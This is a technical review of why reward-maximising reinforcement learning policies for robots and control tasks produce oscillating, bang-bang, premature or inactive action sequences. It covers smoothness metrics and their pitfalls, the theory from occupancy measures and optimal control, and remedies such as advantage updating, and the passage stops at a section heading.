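# Temporal incoherence in reward-maximising reinforcement learning policies and the methods that limit it

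## Policies, returns and the forms of incoherence over time

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and reward. The agent observes its surroundings, takes an action, receives a reward, which is a number that rates the outcome, and repeats the cycle, often dozens of times a second. Engineers use it to train controllers for robots, drones and simulated cars, and programs that play video games. Training aims to maximise the total reward. An agent can earn a high total even when its actions make little sense as a sequence, a problem called temporal incoherence. For example, a motor command may reverse at every step, a car may begin lane changes and abandon them, or a program that ought to act on a signal may never do so.

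### From rewards to a policy

The usual model of the problem is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and a rule that gives the probability of every next state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy, written π, maps each state to an action or to probabilities of actions, and is now usually a neural network.

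*Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) presents a task small enough to follow by hand. The agent has to bring a value c to a goal g. It observes only the gap between them, s = g − c, and its action is added directly to c. There is no inertia or noise, so the ideal policy is to act by exactly the gap, a = s.

Suppose the reward after each step is minus the size of the gap that remains. The return from step t is the sum of rewards from then on, with later rewards counting for less:

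G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

Training optimises the policy for the highest expected return. The discount factor γ is just below 1, commonly 0.99. At that value, a reward 100 steps away counts about 0.37 times as much as an immediate one, and a controller that acts 50 times a second takes those 100 steps in two seconds.

The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. For example, if the goal is fixed, the gap is 0.2 and the policy is ideal from the next step on, an action of 0.2 closes the gap at once and has a value of 0. An action of 0.3 overshoots by 0.1, which the next action corrects, so its value is −0.1.

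Policy gradient methods adjust the network's parameters θ in whatever direction raises the expected return. The oldest and simplest, REINFORCE, runs whole episodes and then makes each action it took more likely in proportion to the return that followed. It does so by minimising the loss

L = −E[ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) · G_t ]

Every action in a lucky episode gets credit, including the pointless ones, so the updates are noisy. *A Survey and Critique of Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists this high variance as a main limitation of policy gradient methods.

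Actor-critic methods reduce the noise by adding a second network, the critic, to the policy, which is called the actor. The critic estimates the value of the actor's actions and, according to *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), supplies a critique at each step that drives the actor's updates. In the simplest version, the actor directly maximises the critic's estimate, Q(s, π_θ(s)), so an error in the critic becomes an error in the policy. Two actor-critic algorithms recur in nearly all the experiments on incoherence. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) weights each action's log-probability by its advantage, meaning how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state, and limits the size of each update. Soft actor-critic (SAC) adds an entropy bonus to the reward, which favours keeping the choice of action random.

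None of these formulas contains the difference between consecutive actions, so they do not constrain it directly. How much a policy's actions change from one step to the next depends partly on how steeply its output varies with its input. The Lipschitz constant of a policy is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input. If the constant is K, the actions for two states a distance d apart differ by at most K·d. In the tracking task, the ideal policy has a constant of 1, while a policy that switches from full reverse to full forward as the gap crosses zero has no finite constant.

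Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two properties that the constant combines. Temporal smoothness is low sensitivity to changes between consecutive inputs along a trajectory. Spatial smoothness is low sensitivity to small changes of input in any direction. In a noiseless simulation, only temporal smoothness affects oscillation. Spatial smoothness also matters with a real sensor, because sensor noise shifts the input in directions that no trajectory would take.

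### Five ways for a sequence of actions to go wrong

Suppose actions in the tracking task can range from −1 to 1, but a policy uses only those two values. If the gap is 0.2, the policy pushes forward by 1, which changes the gap to −0.8. It then pushes back by 1, which returns the gap to 0.2, and the cycle repeats forever. Mysore and colleagues found that standard algorithms learned something close to this two-valued policy, even though the correct policy is linear. They also found that an agent that learned to oscillate early seemed to stay stuck in that behaviour for the rest of training.

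That policy shows two faults that can also occur separately. One is oscillation, meaning rapid changes of action that the task does not require. *Addressing Action Oscillations through Learning Policy Inertia* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2021) describes it in agents that choose from a short list of actions, none more extreme than another. One agent plays the video game Pong well but shakes its bat up and down for no reason. Another, driving along a simulated motorway, keeps switching between changing lanes, accelerating and braking.

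Control engineers call switching between extremes bang-bang control. The term describes which values a policy uses, so a few full-strength pushes in a row count as bang-bang control even though they don't oscillate. In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) found that trained policies free to pick any value in a range kept going to its boundaries, most clearly in walking, four-legged running and spinning an object with a finger. When the task was to swing up a pole on a cart and then balance it, the policy used the extremes for the swing and near-zero actions for the balancing.

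A policy that outputs probabilities can be incoherent before its actions show it. In *Dynamical Priors as a Training Objective in Reinforcement Learning*, Subaharan (2026) studied agents that observe a single noisy signal and must decide when to act. The probability of acting may jump from near zero to near one after a tiny change in the signal, which makes it a misleading measure of the agent's confidence. In a related failure, premature commitment, the agent acts on a brief spike. In one of Subaharan's environments, the signal fluctuates and then starts to drift slowly upward at a random time, and the agent should wait until the change has lasted before acting.

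The opposite failure is inactivity. If acting too early reduces reward and the right moment is hard to learn, an agent can settle on a low, almost constant probability of acting, so its policy looks the most stable when plotted.

### What it costs

The most obvious effect of oscillating commands is mechanical damage. Kwak and Hwang (2026), in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, cite excessive wear and shortened component life. Oscillation also wastes energy. An earlier learned controller for the drone that Mysore and colleagues worked on could overheat the motors or make the drone unflyable. Their smoother controller cut power consumption by almost 80%.

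Oscillation that does no harm in simulation can ruin a policy on hardware. Ahn and colleagues used PPO to train a robot arm to bring its tip to a target and hold it within 5 cm for one second. The policies succeeded 88.5% of the time in simulation, but on the real arm they succeeded on only one target out of 36 (2.8%). The arm swung more widely than it had in simulation and could not stay near the target. In a second task, placing a cube, the arm only has to arrive and let go. Success with the same algorithm fell less on this task, from 99.3% in simulation to 40% on the real arm, although the real arm had only ten trials. Other differences between the simulator and the real arm may have contributed, and Ahn and colleagues deliberately trained without the randomised simulation that usually eases the transfer. But success fell most on the task that required the arm to hold its position, which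 suggests that oscillation caused much of the failure.

Policies on real machines also meet situations outside their training. Christmann, Luo and colleagues (2024) report in *Benchmarking Smoothness and Reducing High-Frequency Oscillations in Continuous Control Policies* that ordinary policies produced sudden bursts of rapid oscillation when they lifted a four-legged robot off the ground or flipped it over. They did not run one handstand policy on the robot because they feared breaking it.

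The harm to people depends on the setting. Chen and colleagues point to poor user experience and, in driving, to danger. A passenger in a car that twitches between lanes has reason to worry even if the car arrives on time. Premature commitment and inactivity do a different kind of harm because the decision itself is wrong or missing, and filtering the output cannot fix that.

### Putting a number on it

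One motor command can be judged by eye from a plot. A robot with a dozen joints needs a measure. Earlier work had looked for tall peaks in the frequency spectrum of the control signal, but Mysore and colleagues observed that signals from neural networks often spread over many frequencies with no distinct peak. Their smoothness score adds up the whole spectrum instead. A Fourier transform splits the recorded actions into components that each oscillate at a single frequency, and the score weights every component by its frequency:

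Sm = (2 / (n f_s)) Σ M_i f_i

Here M_i is the amplitude of component i, f_i is its frequency in hertz, n is the number of components, and f_s is the number of samples per second. A lower value means a smoother signal.

If a controller is sampled 50 times a second, the fastest oscillation its samples can represent is 25 Hz, a reversal at every step. The two-valued tracking policy produces exactly this oscillation. In the sum, a component at 25 Hz has a weight of 2 × 25 / 50 = 1 and a component at 1 Hz has a weight of 2 × 1 / 50 = 0.04, so at equal amplitude the fast one adds 25 times as much to the score. A tremor of amplitude 0.04 at 25 Hz therefore adds as much as a swing of amplitude 1 at 1 Hz, and a single score is not enough to tell which of the two a robot has.

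Because amplitude enters the sum, the score grows with the size of the actions as well as their speed. The share of action variation that falls in a high-frequency band avoids this dependence. *Athena-WBC* (2026), a study of whole-body control for humanoid robots, reports a high-frequency ratio of 0.063 for a controller trained without smoothness terms and 0.009 for the baseline trained with them. However, because the ratio ignores amplitude, a robot that barely moves but trembles slightly will have a bad ratio even though it does no damage.

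For agents that choose from a list of actions, Chen and colleagues use the action oscillation ratio, the fraction of steps on which the action differs from the previous one. The ratio is easy to interpret, but it counts necessary and pointless lane changes alike.

Subaharan measures the probabilities themselves over 40 runs of 100 steps for each agent and environment. Here p_t is the probability of acting at step t.

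- The largest one-step change is the maximum of |p_t − p_{t−1}| over a run. Subaharan calls it jerk, a word that engineers reserve for the rate of change of acceleration.
- The count of boundary crossings is the number of times p_t passes 0.5 in either direction.
- The variance of decision time is taken across runs, where the decision time is the first step at which p_t exceeds 0.6.

The number of boundary crossings and the largest change in probability reveal different faults. A probability that alternates between 0.49 and 0.51 crosses the boundary at every step, but its largest change is 0.02. A probability that jumps once from 0.1 to 0.9 has a single crossing and a largest change of 0.8. If only one measure were used, one of the two policies would look well behaved.

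Work on robot manipulation mostly measures differences between successive actions. *Beyond Task Success* (Mai, Zhu and Do, 2026) computes the change from one action to the next, the change in that change, and a third difference that corresponds to jerk in engineering. Many of these robots execute action chunks, which are short sequences of actions chosen all at once, and the command can change abruptly from one chunk to the next. *Beyond Task Success* and *ODEAction* (2026) therefore both report the jump at chunk boundaries separately.

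### When a good score means little

A constant signal has no component above 0 Hz, so a policy that always outputs the same action gets a perfect smoothness score. It also has no boundary crossings, no one-step change and no variance in decision time. In Subaharan's tests, plain REINFORCE agents scored zero on both crossings and decision-time variance in two of three environments because they never committed to a decision. When Christmann and colleagues tried one network constraint on a robot hand that has to turn a cube, the smoothness score improved from 1.82 to 0.09. Judged on smoothness alone, this was the best result in their benchmark, but the return fell from 5,025 to 166.

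Mai and colleagues found the same problem in robot policies that learn from demonstrations rather than reward. They devised a check for it called the low-motion failure rate, which is the percentage of all episodes in which the robot failed and its actions hardly changed. On a hard set of two-armed tasks, a policy called π0.5 succeeded in 44.3% of episodes, and 53.0% were low-motion failures. In nearly all its failures, the robot was close to standing still, which made its motion look smooth. A second policy, FastWAM, succeeded in 67.3% of episodes, and the remaining 32.7% were all low-motion failures.

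*ODEAction* deals with this by computing smoothness only on the episodes each method completes successfully. This excludes the idle robots but introduces another bias, because a weak method may succeed only on the easy episodes and have its smoothness judged on those. Mai and colleagues conclude that motion measures are most informative when the policies have high or similar success rates. This seems right, but it restricts when these measures are useful, because making a policy smoother often changes how well it does the task.

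Variance of decision time has a weakness unrelated to inactivity. In the environment where the drift starts at a random moment, a policy that correctly waits for the drift should commit at different steps in different runs. An agent that always acts at step 30, whatever the signal does, would have zero variance. The delay between the start of the drift and the decision would be a better measure.

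A bad score can also mislead, because the measures count changes in action without distinguishing necessary changes from unnecessary ones. In problems where the aim is to reach a state in the least time, bang-bang control, which switches between extreme actions, is often provably optimal. Seyde and colleagues found that policies restricted to the two extremes generally performed on a par with ordinary ones on standard benchmarks. Some tasks may need quick changes of action, and Kwak and Hwang give this as the reason their smoothing method lowered the average return of a one-legged hopping robot from 2,902 to 2,691. The standard deviations are around 1,000, however, so the drop may be noise.

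Smoothness scores are unsafe to compare between tasks for the same reason. Mysore and colleagues warned of this when they introduced the score, and Christmann and colleagues repeat that a good value differs from one environment to another. Christmann and colleagues also describe the score as independent of the control frequency, but this is true only for oscillation counted in cycles per step. What matters for a gearbox is oscillation in hertz, and the same 1 Hz sway has a weight of 0.04 at 50 samples a second but 0.004 at 500.

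Comparing smoothness scores between papers is no more reliable, even on the same task. Four papers apply the score to policies trained without smoothing for landing a simulated spacecraft (LunarLander) and swinging up a pendulum.

| Source | SAC, LunarLander: return | Smoothness score | PPO, Pendulum: return | Smoothness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mysore and colleagues | 278 | 0.00814 | −669 | 0.00929 |
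| Christmann and colleagues | – | – | −944 | 0.77 |
| Kwak and Hwang | 279 | 0.289 | −169 | 0.383 |
| Ahn and colleagues | 276 | 0.424 | −218 | 0.469 |

In the LunarLander columns, the returns agree to within about 1%, but the smoothness scores differ by a factor of more than 50. The same large gap separates the earliest paper from the others on the pendulum, which suggests that the scores were calculated differently, although policies that land equally well could in principle differ that much in smoothness. The formula does not specify how to scale the amplitudes M_i. Some Fourier routines divide the sum by the number of samples and others do not, and over an episode of a few hundred steps that choice alone could produce a gap of this order. Smoothness scores are therefore worth comparing only when they come from the same code on the same task, and alongside the returns.

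## Why maximising return leaves the sequence of actions open

A return is a sum of rewards, and each reward depends on one state and one action. The order of the actions affects the return only through the states it leads to and when the rewards arrive. If a steady sequence and a jumpy one lead to the same rewards at the same times, they have the same return, and training can produce either.

### Return depends only on visits

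The expected return of a policy can be rearranged by grouping its terms by state and action:

J(π) = Σ_t γ^t E[ r(s_t, a_t) ] = Σ_{s,a} μ(s, a) r(s, a)

μ(s, a) = Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a)

The occupancy μ(s, a) is the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits counting for less. Two policies with the same occupancy have the same expected return, whatever the reward.

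Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, give an example of how different such policies can be. It has one state and two actions, one that continues the episode and one that ends it. With a discount factor of 0.9, a policy that always continues twice and then stops has discounted visits of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 for continuing and 0.81 for stopping. A policy without memory that continues with probability 1.9/2.71, about 0.70, has the same discounted visits. The first policy's episodes always last three steps, while 30% of the second's end after one step and 4% last ten steps or more. Laroche and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, every policy with memory has a memoryless counterpart with the same occupancy.

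### Two identical heaters

Suppose a room has two identical heaters, A and B. At each of ten steps the agent turns on one of them and receives a reward of 1 because the room is warm. There are 2^10 = 1,024 possible sequences, and all of them have an undiscounted return of 10. Only two of them use the same heater throughout, and another 18 switch heaters once. If the agent chooses at random, each of the last nine steps has an even chance of differing from the step before, so the agent switches 4.5 times on average.

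Changing the reward for each heater cannot fix this. Consider three ways of choosing, each of which uses either heater with probability one half at every step:

| Rule | Average switches | Return | Return after a charge of 0.1 per switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin once and keep that heater | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Toss a coin at every step | 4.5 | 10 | 9.55 |
| Toss a coin once, then alternate | 9 | 10 | 9.1 |

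The three rules have the same occupancy, so any reward that depends only on the state and the action gives them equal expected returns. A penalty for switching actions has to give them different expected returns, so no such reward can express it. Letting the reward also depend on the next state does not help, because the next state here is always the same.

The reward can penalise a change of action if the state includes the previous action. Choosing B after A and choosing B after B are then different state-action pairs with separate occupancies. Seyde and colleagues added the previous action to the state when they experimented with a penalty on differences between actions. Some physical states already contain part of this information. For example, the state of a motor that responds slowly still partly reflects the last command.

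A designer could instead give a reward of 1.1 for using heater A and 1 for using heater B, and the best policy would then never switch. But this reward favours A, and steadiness is only a side effect. An agent that alternates between the heaters would earn 10.5, more than the 10 earned by an agent that always uses B.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves a similar result for a grid world in which the state is the agent's position. A reward can make "always go left" the best policy, but no reward on states and actions can make the four policies of always moving in one direction better than all others. A smaller example in the paper, with two states and two actions, shows why. Suppose the aim is to make only the two policies that take different actions in the two states optimal. If both are optimal, then both actions are optimal in both states, so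 the policies that repeat a single action are optimal too. The same reasoning rules out making only the repeating policies optimal.

### When a deterministic policy switches

The state never changes in the heater example, so a deterministic policy without memory always takes the same action. Such a policy can switch if the observation varies. For example, an agent that observes the temperature might use heater A below 20 °C and heater B above. If the reading wavers around 20 °C, the policy switches at every crossing. Because the heaters are equally good on both sides of the boundary, this switching loses no return, and a tiny error in the learned values is enough to create the boundary.

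Soft actor-critic's objective favours switching in this example. Since the returns are tied, only its bonus for randomness distinguishes the policies. That bonus is highest with even odds at every step, which produce 4.5 switches on average. Taking the most probable action after training removes the randomness, but when the probabilities are nearly equal, small errors determine which action that is.

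Exact ties are unusual in practice, but near-ties seem to be common. In *Selective Growing Q-Networks (SGQN)*, Nooranbakht, Basiri Azad and Bödecker (2026) trained agents on eight simulated control tasks, with nine possible settings for each motor command. They averaged each setting's estimated action value over the states where the network evaluated it. The gap between the highest and lowest of the nine averages was typically between 0.5% and 2.9% of their mean, depending on the task. Averaging over states can hide larger differences within a single state, so these figures probably understate how much the choice matters in some states. But small gaps are expected when an agent acts many times a second. With a constant reward and a discount factor of 0.99, one step contributes only 1% of the return, and the next action can often correct a poor one.

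### Rewards that favour abrupt changes

In some tasks the action that maximises return really does jump. The theory comes from optimal control, which studies the best way to steer a system whose equations are known. Suppose the state changes at the rate

ds/dt = f(s) + g(s)·a, with a between −1 and 1

Here f is the state's rate of change without any action, and g is how strongly the action pushes each part of the state. The rate of change is linear in the action, as it is when a motor's torque adds directly to a joint's acceleration. The aim is to maximise the total over time of r(s) − c(a), a reward for the state minus a cost for the action.

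Pontryagin's maximum principle, named after the mathematician Lev Pontryagin, gives a condition that the optimal action must meet at every moment. It has to maximise a quantity called the Hamiltonian:

H = r(s) − c(a) + p·(f(s) + g(s)·a)

The costate vector p measures how much a small change in each part of the state would add to future reward. Only two terms contain the action, so the optimal action maximises σa − c(a), where σ = p·g(s) is the future benefit per unit of action.

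An action a between −1 and 1 has benefit σa. Without a penalty on actions, the objective is linear in a, so the optimal action is 1 when σ is positive and −1 when σ is negative, however small σ is. With a penalty of |a|, acting is worthwhile only if the benefit per unit exceeds 1, so the optimal action is 0 when σ is between −1 and 1 and full force in the direction of σ beyond that range. Engineers call this bang-off-bang control. With a penalty of a², the optimal action is σ/2, limited to the range −1 to 1.

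| Action cost | Best action at σ = 0.4 | At σ = −0.4 | At σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Absolute value of a | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Square of a | 0.2 | −0.2 | 1 |

If actions carry no penalty, the best action jumps from one end of its range to the other as σ drifts from 0.4 to −0.4. With a squared penalty on actions, it changes gradually, by a total of 0.4.

Such a jump may happen only once. In *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC*, Shamass (2026) used a frictionless cart that has to slow almost to a stop near a target in the fewest steps. The optimal solution is full thrust one way, then a single switch to full thrust the other way. With a reward of −1 per step, ordinary soft actor-critic scored −31.6, against −30.3 for a hand-built controller that follows the optimal rule. A version with an extra term that pushed actions towards the extremes used near-full thrust on 99% of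 steps but reached the target from only 2% of starting points, because it did not switch at the right time.

The ordinary agent's behaviour also shows how little the return constrains the actions. In theory, intermediate thrust is never optimal on this task, yet the agent used at least 90% of full thrust on only 32% of steps and still took barely one step longer than the optimal controller.

Rapid switching can arise when σ stays at zero for a while. The principle then does not determine the action, and the best choice may be an intermediate value. For example, holding a robot arm still against gravity might take 30% of full force. A controller limited to full force up or down can average this by pushing up 65% of the time and down 35%. The faster it alternates, the less the arm moves. In continuous time, the best two-valued controller may have to switch infinitely often in a finite period,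 which is called chattering, whereas a digital controller can switch at most once per step.

At high control frequencies, chattering hardly affects a reward that depends on position. If a mass accelerates at 1 m/s² and the acceleration reverses direction every 0.02 seconds, the mass stays within 0.05 mm of its central position. If the acceleration reverses every second, the mass swings 12.5 cm to either side.

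### The evidence from two-valued policies

Before 2021, researchers had often noticed trained policies choosing the lowest or highest motor command available, but mostly treated this as something to prevent. Seyde and colleagues tested how much return depended on the commands in between. They used four algorithms: PPO, soft actor-critic, maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (MPO), which fits the policy to actions that the critic rates highly, and DreamerV2, which learns a model of its environment from images. These algorithms ordinarily draw each command from a bell-shaped Gaussian distribution. They replaced it with a Bernoulli distribution, a weighted coin toss between the lowest and highest command.

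The two-valued version matched the ordinary one on most tasks, but it did worse with soft actor-critic on the cart-pole tasks and with DreamerV2 on the object-spinning task. Its return was also lower where the reward penalised large actions.

Equal returns could mean that the ordinary policies were already using the extremes, or that the values in between made little difference. To find out which, Seyde and colleagues sorted the ordinary MPO policies' commands over 1,000 steps into eleven bins from lowest to highest. The counts showed the preference for extremes described in the previous section. This supports the first explanation for walking, four-legged running and object spinning.

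Better exploration during training cannot be the main reason two-valued policies matched the returns of Gaussian policies despite being cruder controllers. Seyde and colleagues tested this with imitation, which largely removed the need to explore. New policies learned to copy a trained Gaussian policy's actions in the states they themselves visited. The two-valued student learned from those actions after conversion to the two extremes. It did about as well as the Gaussian student on every task except humanoid walking, which seemed to need intermediate commands.

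Penalising large actions, the obvious remedy, can stop an agent from exploring. Seyde and colleagues made three tasks harder by giving reward only for good performance, and then added a penalty of half the mean squared action. The Gaussian policies avoided the penalty by learning to do almost nothing, and their returns converged to zero. Policies that could choose between the two extreme actions and zero failed in the same way. Policies limited to the two extremes still solved the tasks. All their actions were the same size, so they could not lower the penalty by staying still, and they eventually found the reward through large random actions.

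When the reward was frequent enough to guide learning, penalties on the size and change of actions made the Gaussian policies smoother. But on four-legged running, the penalties reduced the return on the original task and made the policies only slightly more robust to faults such as delayed or noisy sensors.

Two-valued control is still competitive on some tasks. In the 2026 comparison by Nooranbakht and colleagues, two-valued MPO had the highest return on both two-legged tasks, 738 for running and 967 for walking. Their own method, with up to nine values per command, reached 713 and 957, but on a swimming task two-valued MPO reached only 485 against 715. The methods also differ in how they learn, so the number of available values may not explain these gaps.

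Recent work also suggests that abrupt actions can raise return. According to *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026), reinforcement learning tends to exploit high-frequency signals to achieve high reward. *DAMPER* (2026) reports a clear trade-off between smoothness and return in several locomotion settings. This trade-off is weaker evidence than Pontryagin's principle, because a smoothing method can also lower return by making learning harder.

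### Why learned options shrink to single steps

One way to get longer, more coherent behaviour is to let the agent choose among options. An option is a sub-policy, such as "walk to the door", that runs for several steps. Its termination function β(s) gives the probability of stopping in state s. When an option stops, a higher-level policy chooses the next one. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (2016) introduced a way to learn the sub-policies and termination functions together by following the gradient of the return.

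In principle, long options cannot raise the best achievable return. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) explains that single actions are always enough to represent an optimal policy, and that a fixed set of options may exclude it. Options help an agent learn faster, explore better and plan more easily, but the return of the finished policy measures none of these benefits.

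The training rule for termination also works against long options. It changes β(s) according to the advantage of the current option:

A(s, o) = Q(s, o) − V(s)

Here Q(s, o) is the value of continuing with option o, and V(s) is the average value of choosing again. A positive advantage lowers the probability of stopping, and a negative one raises it.

Suppose there are two options, worth 10 and 9.9. The higher-level policy picks the better one 90% of the time and otherwise chooses at random, so it picks the better one 95% of the time overall. The average value of choosing again is 9.995. Relative to that average, the better option has an advantage of only 0.005, while the worse one has a disadvantage of 0.095. The pressure to stop the worse option is therefore 19 times as strong as the pressure to continue the better one, even though their values differ by only 1%.

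Noisy value estimates make this worse. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *The Termination Critic*, point out that another option often looks better during training simply because of this noise. If two options are equally good, noise can make each look worse in turn, and an option becomes more likely to stop when it looks worse. Stopping does not reduce the return, because the agent can immediately choose the same option again.

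*When Waiting is not an Option* (Harb, Bacon and colleagues, 2017) reports that without a correction, the probability of ending an option rose quickly to 100% on four Atari games, so every option lasted one step. To prevent this, the paper adds a deliberation cost, which is a penalty for switching options.

### When maximising return produces steady actions

Return does favour coherent actions if switching has consequences in the task itself. Suppose each heater gives no heat during its first step after being turned on. An agent that never switches now earns a return of 9 over ten steps, and each switch reduces that by 1. Choosing at random earns 4.5 on average, and alternating every step earns 0. The reward needs no separate switching penalty because the state now includes which heater is warm.

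A penalty on effort can have a similar effect, depending on its form. If the force is squared, the penalty is 0.09 per step for holding the robot arm with a constant force of 0.3, and 1 for switching between full force up and down. If the absolute force is used, the penalty for the constant force is 0.3 per step, the same as the average for pushing up at full force 30% of the time and resting otherwise. The absolute penalty therefore removes the wasteful downward pushes but does not favour a steady force over pulses. Neither penalty would help with the original heaters, since A and B take the same effort.

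Seyde and colleagues trained two-valued and Gaussian policies to swing up a pendulum, and the results were as expected. Without a penalty on actions, the two-valued policy learned faster. With a squared penalty, the Gaussian policy earned more reward because it could balance the pendulum with small actions, while the two-valued policy kept incurring the penalty for full force.

But an algorithm may not learn steady actions even when the reward favours them. In the tracking task from the previous section, the policy that alternates between full forward and full reverse loses 0.5 per step on average, while the ideal policy loses nothing once it has closed the gap. Yet the algorithms that Mysore and colleagues tested came closer to the alternating policy. Since the reward favours the ideal policy, this failure must come from how the algorithms learn.

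## How errors in a learned value function make actions flip

A learning agent relies on a network's estimates of the action values and favours the action with the highest estimate. The action gap is the difference in value between the best action and the second best, and an error larger than this gap can reverse their order. The error varies from state to state, so the top-ranked action can change from one step to the next even when the true best action stays the same.

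### Why the gap shrinks when an agent acts more often

Suppose an agent chooses an action every δ seconds and holds it until the next choice. The state changes at the rate F(s, a), the reward is r(s, a) per second, and γ is now the discount over one second. V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy throughout. The value of an action is the reward during the step plus the discounted value of the state s′ at its end:

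Q(s, a) = r(s, a) δ + γ^δ V(s′)

Over a short step, the state moves by about F(s, a) δ, so V changes by about V′(s)·F(s, a) δ, where V′ is the slope of V. The discount γ^δ is about 1 + δ ln γ. Multiplying out and dropping terms in δ² gives

Q(s, a) ≈ V(s) + δ [ r(s, a) + V′(s)·F(s, a) + V(s) ln γ ]

The first term, V(s), is the same for every action, so actions differ only in the bracketed term, which is multiplied by δ. Halving the time step therefore halves the action gap, and in the limit as δ goes to zero, Q equals V and contains no information about which action is better. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019) prove this for systems without randomness in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*. They credit the informal argument to Leemon Baird, who made it in the early 1990s.

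The proof requires V to be smooth, but V is not smooth everywhere. A pendulum that has to swing up, for example, can reach the top directly from some starting points but needs an extra swing from others. V jumps at the boundary between these two sets of starting points, and an action there can matter a great deal however briefly it lasts.

Suppose one action earns 1 more unit of reward per second than another. The gap between their values is then 0.2 at 5 decisions a second and 0.02 at 50. If each value estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference between the two estimates has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √2, or about 0.141. The worse action gets the higher estimate with probability Φ(−gap/0.141), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

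| Decisions per second | Action gap | Chance of choosing the worse action | Changes of action per second | Return lost per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 8% | 0.7 | 0.08 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 44% | 25 | 0.44 |
| 500 | 0.002 | 49% | 250 | 0.49 |

The fourth column assumes new errors at every step. An agent that chose at random would lose 0.5 per second, so at 50 decisions a second this agent does little better than chance. Unlike switching between two identical heaters, this switching causes a loss, because the agent makes many tiny mistakes.

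Independent errors are close to the worst case. A network usually makes similar errors for two actions in the same state, and the shared part cancels when the actions are compared. If the two errors had a correlation of 0.99, the chance of a wrong choice at 50 decisions a second would fall back to 8%. Errors in neighbouring states are similar too, so a wrong action may last for several steps instead of alternating with the right one. Still, for any given level of error, acting more often makes the ranking less reliable. Training also changes the errors, so the top-ranked action in a given state can change between updates, which is one form of policy churn.

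### Learning the difference between actions separately

Baird's remedy, advantage updating, is to learn the contents of the bracket directly. It defines a rescaled advantage,

A(s, a) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / δ

which does not vanish as the time step shrinks. In the example, the two actions' advantages differ by 1 at every decision rate.

Training one network for V and another for A, and combining them as Q = V + δA, prevents errors in V from directly affecting the ranking of actions, because V is the same for every action. Dividing a finished estimate of Q by δ would not help, because the error would grow by the same factor as the gap between actions. At 50 decisions a second, a gap of 0.02 with an error of 0.1 would become a gap of 1 with an error of 5.

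To make this work, Tallec and colleagues fix the advantage of the policy's own action at zero by subtracting it from the advantage of every action. Otherwise, the same Q could come from many pairs of V and A, because any amount added to A could be subtracted from V. They also make the learning rates proportional to δ. They prove that if the rates shrink faster than δ, the networks stop learning as δ approaches zero, and that if the rates shrink more slowly, the parameters can grow without bound almost at once.

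The experiments compared Deep Advantage Updating with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an actor-critic algorithm with a deterministic actor. Deep Advantage Updating performed reasonably at every time step tested on a pendulum, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot called Ant. DDPG got worse at short time steps on Ant and on a running robot called Half-Cheetah, and became erratic on the pendulum. It was unclear whether Deep Advantage Updating's performance on Half-Cheetah was independent of the time step, and the cart-pole results were too noisy to interpret. The experiments measured returns, not smoothness, so they show that the agent learns better at high decision rates but not that its actions change less often.

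Randomness in the environment limits the remedy. In *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Wiltzer, Bellemare and colleagues (2024) studied agents that learn the whole distribution of returns for each action. When the state follows a random walk with drift, holding an action for time δ shifts the average outcome in proportion to δ, but the random part of the movement grows with √δ. They prove that the distance between two actions' return distributions can shrink as slowly as √δ, while the distance between their averages shrinks as δ.

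No single rescaling keeps the actions' averages apart and also keeps the spread around them constant as the time step δ shortens. Dividing by δ keeps the averages apart, but the spread grows without limit. Dividing by √δ keeps the spread constant, but the averages still converge, though more slowly than without rescaling. In simulated option trading, a small difference with constant noise was easier to learn than a large difference with larger noise. The agent that divided by √δ had the highest return at all but the two lowest decision rates, and Deep Advantage Updating was inconsistent.

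### Smoothing the value estimates over time

Another approach is to reduce the error instead of enlarging the gap. Thodoroff, Pineau and colleagues (2018), in *Temporal Regularization in Markov Decision Process*, did this by tying each state's value to the value of the state before it. An ordinary critic learns V(s_t) from the target r_t + γV(s_{t+1}). Their version mixes in the previous state:

target = r_t + γ [ (1 − β) V(s_{t+1}) + β V(s_{t−1}) ]

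If β is 0.2, the next state's value is 10 and the previous state's is 6, the bracketed term is 9.2 instead of 10. The estimates vary less between training runs but are biased. The bias disappears if the sequence of states is reversible, meaning that it has the same statistics forwards and backwards, and it is small when states close together in time have similar rewards.

Thodoroff and colleagues tested the idea on an agent with a noisy position sensor walking randomly along a line. As the noise increased, the smoothed value estimate lost less accuracy than the ordinary one. PPO scored higher on several Atari games when they added a version of the smoothing that averages over all earlier states.

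Smoothing the values does not necessarily smooth the actions, because the best action can alternate at every step while the value function changes gradually or, as with the identical heaters, stays constant. The mixing can also narrow the action gap. Of the two mixed values, only the next state's, which is weighted by 1 − β, depends on the action the agent now takes. With β at 0.2, a gap of 0.02 that comes entirely from the next state shrinks to 0.016 in the target, so the ranking improves only if the errors fall by more than a fifth. Thodoroff and colleagues did not measure changes of action, and they proved their results only for evaluating a fixed policy. Later work, including that of Ahn and colleagues, uses the name "temporal regularisation" for a different method, which penalises differences between consecutive actions.

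### When actions come from a continuous range

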